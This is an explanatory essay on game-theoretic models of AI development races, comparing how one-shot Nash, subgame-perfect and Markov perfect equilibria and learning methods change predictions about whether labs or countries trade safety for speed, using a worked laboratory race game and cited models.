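# How the conclusions of AI race models depend on the method used to solve them

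## AI race models and what it means to solve one

An AI race model is a mathematical game in which developers of artificial intelligence, which may be companies or countries, compete to reach some goal first. Each has to choose between working quickly and working safely. Whoever arrives first wins a prize, but careless work makes an accident or a catastrophe more likely. The models descend from the patent race models that economists have studied since the late 1970s, in which firms compete to be first with an invention, but they add the danger of careless work.

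People use these models to argue about policy, and they reach different conclusions. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates that three competing labs would pass through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common speed rule. Gan also concludes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, would not slow them down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that two countries could adopt a moratorium out of self-interest. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, find that when the prize can be won soon, regulation helps only at intermediate levels of risk and may do harm at lower ones.

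Some of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about the race. Some may also come from how each author solved the game, that is, how they got from its rules and rewards to a prediction of what the players will do. There are several methods for doing this, and they can give different predictions for the same game.

### What goes into a race model

The models have much the same components, but in quite different forms. In Han and colleagues' race, on which several later models are based, participants complete a fixed number of development steps. A safe participant moves at speed 1 and takes precautions that lower its payoff at every step. An unsafe one skips the precautions and moves faster. The first to finish each step gets a small benefit, and the first to finish the last step gets a far larger prize. Participants who tie share these rewards. Unsafe work can also end in a setback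 that wipes out a participant's payoff, with a probability proportional to the share of steps it took unsafely.

Gan lets each lab choose what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable, instead of giving it an either-or choice. The odds of winning the prize change smoothly with arrival dates, so a lab slightly behind still has a good chance. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two countries choose between a moratorium and racing. A country that races and wins has an 85 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

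The models differ most in who is harmed when things go wrong. In Han and colleagues' basic model, only the careless participant loses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes instead that a misaligned system harms winner and loser alike. The labs in Gan's model also share the risk, and each gains from arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger it adds. Han and colleagues report that their results hold when setbacks spread to other participants, which is reassuring about their model but is little evidence about other models.

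### The vocabulary, in one small game

A two-by-two example is enough to introduce the terms. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs below. The labels "safe" and "fast" replace the usual "cooperate" and "defect", and the first number in each cell is lab A's payoff.

| | B works safely | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A works safely** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
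| **A goes fast** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy is a complete plan of play. Each lab moves only once, so its strategy is "safe", "fast", or a random choice between them with fixed odds. A payoff is a number that measures how well a player does. When chance is involved, players compare average payoffs. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B works safely, A gets 3 from safe and 5 from fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 from safe and 1 from fast. Fast gives A more in both cases, so it is always A's best response and strictly dominates safe. The same is true for B.

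A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. The only one in this game is for both labs to go fast. Both labs working safely is not an equilibrium, because either could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by switching. Yet each lab gets only 1 at the equilibrium, and would get 3 if both worked safely. *An Application of Evolutionary Game Theory to Social Dilemmas* defines a social dilemma as a game with at least one equilibrium like this, where some other outcome is better for every player.

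### Why a game is not yet a prediction

When a game has a dominant strategy, forecasting what labs will do seems simple, because going fast gives a lab a higher payoff whatever it expects its rival to do. Other payoffs make forecasting harder. In the stag hunt, another of Garrido-Merchán's standard games, two labs that both hold back get 4 each. A lab that goes fast gets 3 whatever the other does, and a lab that holds back alone gets 1. Each lab's best response is to do what the other does, so both holding back and both going fast are Nash equilibria. Holding back has the higher expected payoff only if a lab thinks the chance of its rival also holding back is above two thirds, and the payoffs don't determine whether it will think so.

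A solution concept is a rule for predicting the outcomes of a game from its players, actions and payoffs. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (2019) represents it as a function from a game's characteristics to a set of behaviours. This set can have several members, and the paper notes that when a game has several Nash equilibria, economists have no consensus on which is most likely to arise.

Garrido-Merchán observes that game theorists treat an equilibrium as a self-consistent account of how rational players would behave, without claiming that real players will reach it. Researchers who train learning algorithms treat it as the point where training should end. These two readings differ because, by a well-known impossibility result, no process in which players learn independently of one another reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game from every starting point. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) gives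 this result as the reason the field has so many solution concepts.

### Five ways to solve a race

"Solution method" covers both solution concepts and processes of learning or imitation that a researcher runs until play settles. The methods below differ in what players know and how they use that knowledge.

In a one-shot Nash equilibrium, players choose once and simultaneously, by reasoning about their rivals. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* sets out the standard account, in which everyone knows the structure of the game and that the others are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on without end.

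In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, players also look ahead to every position the game could reach and disregard any threat that the player making it would not want to carry out when the time came. Markov perfect equilibrium is a narrower version in which choices depend only on the current state of the race, such as who leads and by how much.

Imitation requires far less of the players, who copy whoever is doing well and need not understand the game at all. Replicator dynamics describes this in a very large population, where a strategy spreads when it earns more than the average. Models of finite populations add chance, so players sometimes copy someone who is doing worse or switch strategies at random.

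In fictitious play, each player tracks how often the opponent has taken each action. The player then chooses the best response, as if the opponent were picking actions at random with fixed probabilities equal to those frequencies.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning assumes the least prior knowledge. Several agents try actions, receive rewards, and shift towards those that have earned high rewards. Garrido-Merchán stresses that each agent would face an ordinary learning problem if its rivals' behaviour were fixed, but the rivals are learning too, so the problem changes as it learns.

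### The worked game

Comparing the methods requires a race small enough to solve by hand. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a suitable one, which paid volunteers played online in pairs. Each player takes the role of a company and chooses Safe or Unsafe in every round, without seeing the other's choice for that round. Safe moves the company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps.

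The two companies also earn a small amount each round. They divide a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speeds, and a company that played Safe bears a cost of 1. Two Safe companies therefore get 2 − 1 = 1 each, and two Unsafe companies get 2 each. When one plays Unsafe and the other Safe, the Unsafe company gets 2.4 and the Safe company gets 1.6 − 1 = 0.6.

The race lasts at least five rounds and ends with probability 0.2 after the fifth round and each later one. The expected length is 5 + 1/0.2 − 1 = 9 rounds. The volunteers' instructions gave it as ten, an arithmetic error that Fernández Domingos and Han report themselves. The company with more steps at the end wins a prize of 100, and tied companies get 50 each.

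A company that wins or ties for first place may then suffer a setback and lose everything, including its round payoffs. The probability of this setback is the maximum private risk, p, multiplied by the fraction of rounds in which the company played Unsafe. The experiment used values of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 for p. A company that comes second does not face this risk and keeps its round payoffs, however often it played Unsafe. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who later gave the same game to language models, point out this asymmetry in *Humans Are More Diverse*.

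Suppose that a company can follow only one of two plans, Always Safe or Always Unsafe. Four payoffs then describe the whole race.

- Two Always Safe companies tie and run no risk. Each gets half the prize and nine rounds at 1, which makes 50 + 9 = 59.
- Always Safe against Always Unsafe covers 9 steps to the rival's 13.5 in an average race. It wins no prize and faces no draw, and nine rounds at 0.6 leave it with 5.4.
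- Always Unsafe against Always Safe wins 100 and earns nine rounds at 2.4, or 121.6 in all. Every one of its rounds was Unsafe, so it loses the lot with probability p, and its expected payoff is 121.6(1 − p).
- Two Always Unsafe companies tie. Each would have 50 + 18 = 68 before the draw, which gives 68(1 − p).

The average of nine rounds can replace the random length here because these payoffs increase linearly with the number of rounds. This doesn't work for plans that react to the rival, and for those plans Fernández Domingos and Han simulated 10,000 races per pairing.

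| Strategy | Rival's strategy | Expected payoff | p = 0.1 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 121.6(1 − p) | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 68(1 − p) | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

Two companies do better if both are safe than if both are unsafe when p is above 9/68 (about 0.132), because 59 then exceeds 68(1 − p). At p = 0.1, two unsafe companies do slightly better than two safe ones, 61.2 to 59.

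Only the setback creates a dilemma. Within a single round, Unsafe dominates Safe, as fast does in the prisoner's dilemma, but two Unsafe companies also earn more than two Safe ones, 2 each against 1, so neither has reason to regret the outcome. This kind of game is called Deadlock. Over the whole race, the setback can change the order of the payoffs. At p = 0.4, a lone unsafe company earns 73.0, two safe companies earn 59 each, two unsafe companies earn 40.8 each, and a lone safe company earns 5.4, which is the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma. At higher p, the order changes again, and so do the equilibria.

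The game has some odd features that affect how its results should be read. A company that leads by half a step wins the entire prize, which is far larger than anything it can earn round by round. A disaster harms only the company that causes it, a limitation that Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, so the game cannot be used to study catastrophes that harm rivals or bystanders. These features matter little when comparing solution methods, as long as every method is applied to the same game.

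### Where a conclusion comes from

A race model's conclusion can come from the payoffs and timing, the strategies available to the players, or the solution method. Published models tend to differ in all of these, which makes it hard to tell from the literature alone why two models' conclusions differ.

Payoffs and timing can greatly change a race model's conclusions before any solution method is applied. Unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones both in the worked game and in the main example of Han and colleagues. But where the final prize far outweighs the round-by-round benefits, Han and colleagues find that mutual safety is collectively better only above a risk of 1 − 1/1.5, or about 0.33, compared with 0.132 in the worked game. The thresholds differ because Han and colleagues' race ends when someone has completed the required steps, so two unsafe developers both benefit from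 reaching the prize in two thirds of the time. The worked game ends on a schedule that neither company controls, so when both companies move faster, all they gain together is the extra round payoffs. Both thresholds are calculated directly from the payoffs, so changing the solution method could not close the gap between them.

The list of allowed strategies is easier to overlook, but it can change the outcome. Each of Gan's labs picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so no lab can punish a rival that speeds up halfway through. This is an assumption about what the labs can do, and it applies whatever method one uses to solve the model. When Han and colleagues added a strategy that starts safe and then copies the other side, the overall outcome stayed the same in races where the prize was close. In the worked game, however, mutual Always Safe at p = 0.6 and 0.9 is an equilibrium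 of the two-strategy version but stops being one if a company may also open with a single Unsafe round and then copy its rival.

The clearest evidence that the method alone can change the result comes from outside the AI race literature. In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) ran six standard algorithms on games with many equilibria, all of which can be worked out exactly. One game was a version of matching pennies, a simple guessing game, with an added safe option. All six algorithms began this game from the same uniform starting point. On a scale from 0 to 1 that marks position within the set of equilibria, five stopped at 0.333 and fictitious play stopped at 0.

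Leal's games are zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), so every equilibrium has the same value. The choice between equilibria mattered little, and only against opponents who played badly. Races are not zero-sum, so the choice can matter more. Garrido-Merchán studies the stag hunt, where one-shot Nash analysis allows both an equilibrium worth 4 to each player and one worth 3. The players revise their choices in turn, usually picking the option with the higher payoff and occasionally making a mistake. When mistakes are rare, they spend more than 99.99 percent of the time at the equilibrium worth 3.

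A fair test of the method changes only the method and keeps the payoffs, timing and list of strategies the same. If a conclusion disappears when the same game is solved another way, it was an artifact of the method. Fernández Domingos and Han come close to such a test because they search for Nash equilibria and run an imitation process on the same payoff matrix.

The rule of comparing methods on the same list of strategies is hard to follow with subgame-perfect analysis, which can differ from one-shot Nash only when companies have later decisions to anticipate. A company restricted to Always Safe or Always Unsafe makes its only decision before the first round, so the two methods give the same results. For them to differ, the model has to let companies decide again each round. That changes the list of strategies, so the other methods also have to be run on the longer list before any difference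 in results can be attributed to the method.

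## One-shot Nash equilibrium

Much of the AI race literature builds on a model in which each team makes a single decision. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can give up some safety for speed. The paper concludes that more teams and more hostility between them usually make a disaster more likely, and that, surprisingly, more information does too. Each conclusion describes how a Nash equilibrium shifts when the conditions of the race change.

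### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Each of n teams has a capability c, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team that wins with a working AI gets a payoff of 1. A disaster gives every team 0, whereas in the worked game a company can escape a disaster by coming second. If a rival wins with a working AI, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

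Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. A team can add at most one point to its score by dropping all its precautions, so μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, and when μ is small the outcome depends mostly on how far each team cuts its precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the game under three information conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or all capabilities are public. They argue that a team may not know its own capability because AI researchers know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is.

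With no information, suppose that all the teams choose the same s and one of them lowers it by a small ε. Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Its expected payoff is s if it wins and (1 − e)s if it loses, a difference of es, so the higher chance of winning adds εes/μ to its expected payoff. But it would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races its AI is now more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives s = μ/(en), or complete safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) is above 1.

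When capabilities are public, only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability, s the leader's safety level, and e the enmity between the teams. To overtake, the runner-up has to cut its safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth less than s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake if s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its advantage is at least e. With an enmity of 0.5 and an advantage of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

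When enmity is below 1, however, there are other Nash equilibria. In the same example, with ties going to the more capable team, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.3 and the runner-up 0.1. The leader would then lose the race if it became any safer. The runner-up gets 0.15 from losing and would get less than 0.1 from overtaking, so it has no reason to change either. Similar reasoning supports any safety level for the leader between 0.2 and 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues' solution is the safest of these. The others require the runner-up to cut its safety so far that it would rather lose than win, which is a reason to doubt them, but they still satisfy the definition of Nash equilibrium.

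If each team knows only its own capability, it must choose its safety level using probabilities about its rivals. The solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a rule that gives a safety level for every capability x, such that no team gains by departing from the rule while the others follow it. Armstrong and colleagues look for a rule under which the most capable team always wins, so a team of capability x wins with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting the gain from a small cut in safety equal to the loss, as before, gives s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1. The weakest teams therefore take the fewest precautions. Two teams at full enmity, for example, would each choose a safety level of half their own capability, if that is no more than 1.

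The overall probability of disaster is an average over all the capabilities that chance might produce. The formulas below apply while μ is too small for any team to choose complete safety. The formula for public information follows the restatement in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021).

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Probability of disaster |
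|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Every capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) |

Armstrong and colleagues plot the risks as curves. Putting some values into their formulas, including the longer ones for larger μ, gives these probabilities of disaster:

| μ | Enmity | Teams | No information | Own capability | All capabilities |
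|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The levels mean little because nobody knows how to measure μ or e for a real race. People cite the comparisons between rows and columns instead.

### Why enmity, rivals and information add to the danger

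Enmity multiplies the benefit of winning, so the more the teams dislike losing to one another, the more safety they give up to avoid losing. Bova and colleagues use this to study a windfall clause, under which firms promise to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If every firm pledges half and values the donated money as much as the money it keeps, effective enmity falls by half. For two firms with public capabilities and μ = 1, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 67 to 42 percent.

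The number of teams matters because a team's own lack of safety can cause a disaster only if that team wins. With no information, each team would win a fifth of the time without cutting safety if there were five teams, and half the time if there were two. The expected loss from cutting safety is therefore lower with five teams, while the increase in the chance of winning is the same. When capabilities are public, adding teams reduces the average gap between the best two, and the leader's safety depends on that gap.

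When teams know only their own capability, adding rivals affects the risk in two opposite ways. Each team takes fewer precautions at any given capability, but the winner from a larger group is likely to be more capable, and more capable teams are safer. The first effect is larger at μ = 1 and the second at μ = 5, where the risk falls from 3 to 1 percent as the number of teams rises from two to five.

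Information is dangerous in this model because teams can use it to judge when cutting safety will benefit them. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to choose for the average race, in which a small cut in safety seldom changes the winner. A team that knows it is weak expects to win rarely, so it loses little by being reckless. If capabilities are public, the top two teams can see when they are close, and the leader then has to give up safety to stay ahead.

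Whether public or private information is more dangerous depends on the model's other parameters. If skill matters a great deal, private information leads to disaster only when every team happens to be weak, which is rare. Public information is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, which happens more often. But at low enmity and low μ, public information can be safer, because a leader that can see it is far ahead can be careful. Later models vary the information and the number of rivals in other ways, so these results don't settle the effect of either.

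### The worked game under one-shot Nash

Solving the worked game takes two comparisons from its payoff table. Against a safe rival, Safe is at least as good as Unsafe when 59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), so when p is at least 1 − 59/121.6, or about 0.515. Against an unsafe rival, Unsafe is at least as good as Safe when 68(1 − p) ≥ 5.4, so when p is at most 1 − 5.4/68, or about 0.921. Fernández Domingos and Han derive both thresholds.

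| Maximum private risk p | Best response to a safe rival | Best response to an unsafe rival | Equilibrium without random choices | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.132 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Both unsafe | Deadlock |
| 0.132 to 0.515 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Both unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.515 to 0.921 | Safe | Unsafe | Both safe, or both unsafe | Stag hunt |
| Above 0.921 | Safe | Safe | Both safe | Safe dominant |

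The predicted behaviour does not change at 0.132, where mutual safety becomes the better outcome for both companies. A company's private risk can rise from zero to just over 50 percent without changing its equilibrium behaviour.

When p is between 0.515 and 0.921, there are two strict equilibria, meaning that a company does worse if it alone departs from either one. At p = 0.6 there is also a third equilibrium, in which each company picks its plan at random and plays Always Safe with probability 0.68. A company therefore expects to do better by being safe only if it thinks there is more than a 68 percent chance that its rival will be safe too.

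At p = 0.9 the required chance falls to about 3 percent, so a company does better by choosing Safe even if it thinks its rival is very likely to be unsafe. Mutual unsafety would leave each company with an expected 6.8, against 59 for mutual safety. Yet mutual unsafety is still a Nash equilibrium, because a company that is certain its rival will be unsafe gets 5.4 by being safe and 6.8 by being unsafe too. One-shot Nash alone therefore gives a forecaster no grounds for predicting one outcome over the other, at p = 0.6 or at p = 0.9.

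With only these two plans, the game the volunteers played is a deadlock at p = 0.1 and a stag hunt at p = 0.6 and p = 0.9. It is not a prisoner's dilemma at any of these values.

### What the method takes for granted

One-shot Nash equilibrium assumes that players choose once and simultaneously, know the payoffs, and correctly predict what their rivals will do. Bayesian Nash equilibrium slightly relaxes the assumption about payoffs. In Armstrong and colleagues' private-information case, teams don't know their rivals' capabilities, but they do know the range from which those capabilities are randomly drawn, the number of teams and the level of enmity.

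In the worked game, correct expectations matter only in the stag hunt range, because each company has a dominant plan everywhere else. But the method doesn't determine what the companies should expect in that range.

The main argument for Nash equilibrium is that no player has a reason to deviate from it. If everyone in an industry believed a forecast of the labs' behavior that was not an equilibrium, at least one lab would gain by doing something else, and the forecast would fail because people believed it. This also makes the method useful for judging whether companies would keep an agreement. In the worked game, two companies that promise each other to be safe both want to keep the promise at p = 0.6, as long as each trusts the other. At p = 0.4, each would gain by breaking it, however much they trusted each other.

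The method's weakness is that it doesn't explain how players' expectations come to match. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* illustrates this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would both rather be together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and neither friend can work out from the analysis where the other will go.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest how teams might reach the equilibrium: each reduces its safety a little, then a little more, as the others do the same. This is a plausible account of a race to the bottom, but it describes teams reacting to each other over time, while in the paper's model all teams choose once, at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one could model the process instead of "rushing straight to the Nash equilibrium". In a game with one equilibrium, skipping the process may not change the result.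 In a stag hunt, which has more than one, two companies that begin safe and adjust to each other can stay safe, and two that begin unsafe can stay unsafe. The result then depends on where the companies start, which one-shot Nash leaves out.

The method also can't represent how players respond to a rival's moves during the race, but Fernández Domingos and Han found that their volunteers were more likely to play Unsafe after the opponent had done so. Repeated play can also stabilize cooperation that would be unstable in a one-shot game, though this depends on how the race ends.

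### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

AI policy debates about one-shot games mostly concern whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because mutual restraint is an equilibrium only in the stag hunt.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, gives a condition that separates the two. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first country to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. If both move at the same pace, each has a 0.5 chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents catastrophic risks such as losing control of the system.

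A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the race is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Suppose that coming first is worth A = 100, coming second is worth B = 20, and the slower country's chance of winning is x = 0.25. The gain is then 0.25 × 80 = 20. If c is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is 30, neither wants to accelerate alone.

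Even a very large c doesn't remove the bad equilibrium in this model. Once one country has accelerated, the other suffers c anyway, so it may as well accelerate too and recover an even chance of winning. This follows from the assumption that a second accelerating country adds no further risk, which Abraham and colleagues list as one that future work could change. In the worked game, where each company's recklessness adds to its own risk, safety does become the dominant strategy when p is high enough.

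They also assume that both countries judge the risks and rewards in the same way. If one thinks c is 30 and the other thinks it is 10, the second will accelerate whatever the first does. If the first knows this, it will accelerate too, even though it sees the game as a stag hunt.

A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also begins with a prisoner's dilemma. Root models the United States and China and finds that cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. When Root adds other features to the game, powerful new weapons and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the competition worse, while accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

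A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, rejects that label for what it considers realistic levels of risk. It is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media that restraint can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In the essay's model, neither side gains or loses anything if neither builds superintelligence. If one side builds it alone and keeps control, that side gains W and its rival loses W. If the builder loses control, both sides lose a much larger amount, D. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

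Let q be the probability that the winner loses control, W the benefit of winning, and D the harm from doom. Building alone has an expected payoff of (1 − q)W − qD, and pausing together has a payoff of 0, so mutual pausing is an equilibrium once q is at least W/(W + D). This threshold is Ash's 50 percent if doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. According to the essay, even the factor of nine is conservative, since doom probably means extinction, and Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

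Other critics of racing argue similarly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the payoffs assumed by supporters of racing produce a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that those payoffs understate the dangers of racing and may overstate its benefits. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the racers' premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival might go to war to stop the project, and losing control of the system would threaten the state that built it. The paper concludes that informed, rational states are in a trust dilemma, in which they prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to.

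The disagreement here is almost entirely about the payoffs, not how to solve the game. Abraham and colleagues and the 2026 essay both look for Nash equilibria in a two-by-two table, and both find that the answer changes when the danger of racing alone outweighs the benefit. Given the same payoffs, they would reach the same answer. In the worked game, raising p from 0.4 to 0.6 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without any change of method. Ash argues that a country whose rival secretly builds superintelligence would have no time to retaliate. If that is true, it supports treating the race as a one-shot game, which the essay already does.

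*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* derives several of these positions from one model, again by changing the payoffs. When the harm from losing control is low and the two countries are close in capability, both race, and some of these cases are prisoner's dilemmas. At some higher levels of harm, both would prefer a joint pause, but each fears that the other will race. When the harm is higher still, both pause. If one country has a clear lead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it, an outcome that symmetric tables like the RAND one don't produce.

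Showing that the race is a stag hunt would matter a great deal for policy, but it wouldn't show that countries will hold back. The essay correctly points out that its threshold for a stag hunt doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race. But the fear of losing still affects how much a country must trust its rival before it should pause. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 percent and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a country should pause when it thinks its rival is more than 44 percent likely to pause. If losing is three times as bad, that figure rises to 62 percent. Both cases are stag hunts with the same two stable outcomes, and one-shot Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which of them to expect.

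## Equilibrium when rivals can respond: subgame-perfect and Markov perfect analysis

Unlike one-shot Nash equilibrium, subgame-perfect and Markov perfect equilibrium account for how a lab's rivals will react if it slows down. When rivals can react, a strategy has to specify what a player would do in every situation that might come up, and it can include empty threats about situations the player never expects to reach.

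### Credible threats and backward induction

Suppose lab B decides whether to speed up, and lab A sees the decision before responding. If B holds back, each lab gets a payoff of 3. If B speeds up, A can either accept it, which gives B 4 and A 2, or retaliate so fiercely that both get 0.

In one Nash equilibrium, A plans to retaliate if B speeds up, and B holds back. B would lose by speeding up, and A loses nothing by planning a retaliation it never has to carry out. But if B did speed up, A would get 0 by retaliating and 2 by tolerating it, so A would not retaliate and its threat isn't credible.

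Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such plans by requiring each player's strategy to be a best response from every point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. Backward induction finds these equilibria in games with a last move. It starts with what the last player to move would do, then works out what the player before would do knowing that, and so on back to the start. Here A would tolerate B speeding up, so B speeds up.

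Backward induction can rule out cooperation. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each lab gets 3 if both are safe and 1 if both go fast, while a lab that goes fast alone gets 5. If the labs know that they will play exactly ten times, both go fast in the tenth round, because no later round remains in which to punish them. Nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, so they go fast in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

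A known ending would create a similar problem in the worked game. Suppose the race lasted exactly five rounds and both companies had played Safe in the first four. At p = 0.9, a company that played Unsafe in the last round would run a setback risk of 0.9 × 1/5 = 0.18. If its rival played Safe in that round, it would expect 106.4 × 0.82 = 87.2, compared with 55 from playing Safe. If its rival played Unsafe, it would expect 45.9, compared with 4.6. Both companies would therefore play Unsafe in the last round, even at this high a risk.

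### The folk theorem

This unravelling requires a known last round. Suppose instead that after each round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a probability δ of another. Both labs use a grim trigger strategy, working safely until someone goes fast and then going fast forever. A lab that keeps to this expects 3/(1 − δ) in total. A lab that goes fast gets 5 at once and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Staying safe is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. The threat is credible because once both labs are going fast, neither gains by slowing down alone.

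The folk theorem generalises this. When a game repeats without a known end, and the players are patient and observe one another's moves, almost any outcome that gives each player more than it could secure by itself can occur in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. These outcomes include permanent safety, but also long spells of racing broken by occasional restraint. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible but does not predict it.

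It also concerns games that repeat unchanged, whereas each round of a race changes who is ahead, and a lead gained by cheating may outlast any punishment. The same is true of the worked game, even though its random ending removes the known last round. Suppose both companies play Safe for four rounds, and one then plays Unsafe in every round from the fifth. Its rival can never catch up, because no company can move faster than 1.5 steps a round. The rival's harshest response is to play Unsafe too, which lowers the cheater's payoff per round from 2.4 to 2.

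Averaged over possible race lengths, the cheater's expected payoff is still about 81 at p = 0.6 and 64 at p = 0.9, compared with 59 for staying safe. So if companies can choose again each round, no threat can keep both playing safe throughout, even at risk levels where mutual safety is an equilibrium of the two-plan version.

### Markov perfect equilibrium

Markov perfect equilibrium reduces the number of equilibria by requiring strategies to depend only on the current state. The state consists of the facts that affect current and future payoffs, such as each lab's capability and the progress of safety research. Players must therefore act the same way in a given state, regardless of how they reached it.

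Restricting labs to Markov strategies can eliminate many equilibria. Every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the same as the last, so there is no state for a Markov strategy to respond to, and the only Markov perfect equilibrium is for both labs to go fast in every round. This excludes the grim trigger, which is subgame-perfect but depends on past play.

The dynamic analysis of races began with the patent race models of the 1980s, whose history Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. The earliest models gave each firm a single investment decision. From 1983, Fudenberg and colleagues, and then Christopher Harris and John Vickers, let firms observe and respond to their rivals' progress. This allowed the researchers to study how firms pre-empt or leapfrog one another and when a firm that has fallen behind gives up. In a 1983 model of strategic investment,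 Fudenberg and Jean Tirole used a concept called state space equilibrium, which Eric Maskin and Tirole later generalised into Markov perfect equilibrium.

### Racing and pacing against a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh add the danger of a disaster to the patent race. They ask whether profit-seeking firms could hold AI development to a safe pace without government intervention, as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and other AI executives urged in September 2026.

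Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the total of its past development. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Pacing means staying exactly on this threshold, at speed g.

There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster arrives at a hazard rate (a probability per unit of time) that never falls as the distance above the threshold grows. A firm that pauses above the threshold therefore stays in danger until safety catches up. As in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a disaster harms both firms, here by ending all their future profits.

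Before a disaster, a firm earns profits at the rate exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r. Development costs nothing, so a firm's only reasons to slow down are the risk of disaster and its rival's reactions.

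### Where the two cutoffs come from

The starting case is two firms tied on the safety threshold, with all values measured per unit of a firm's current profits. If both firms pace forever, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) and there is no risk, so each firm's future is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)).

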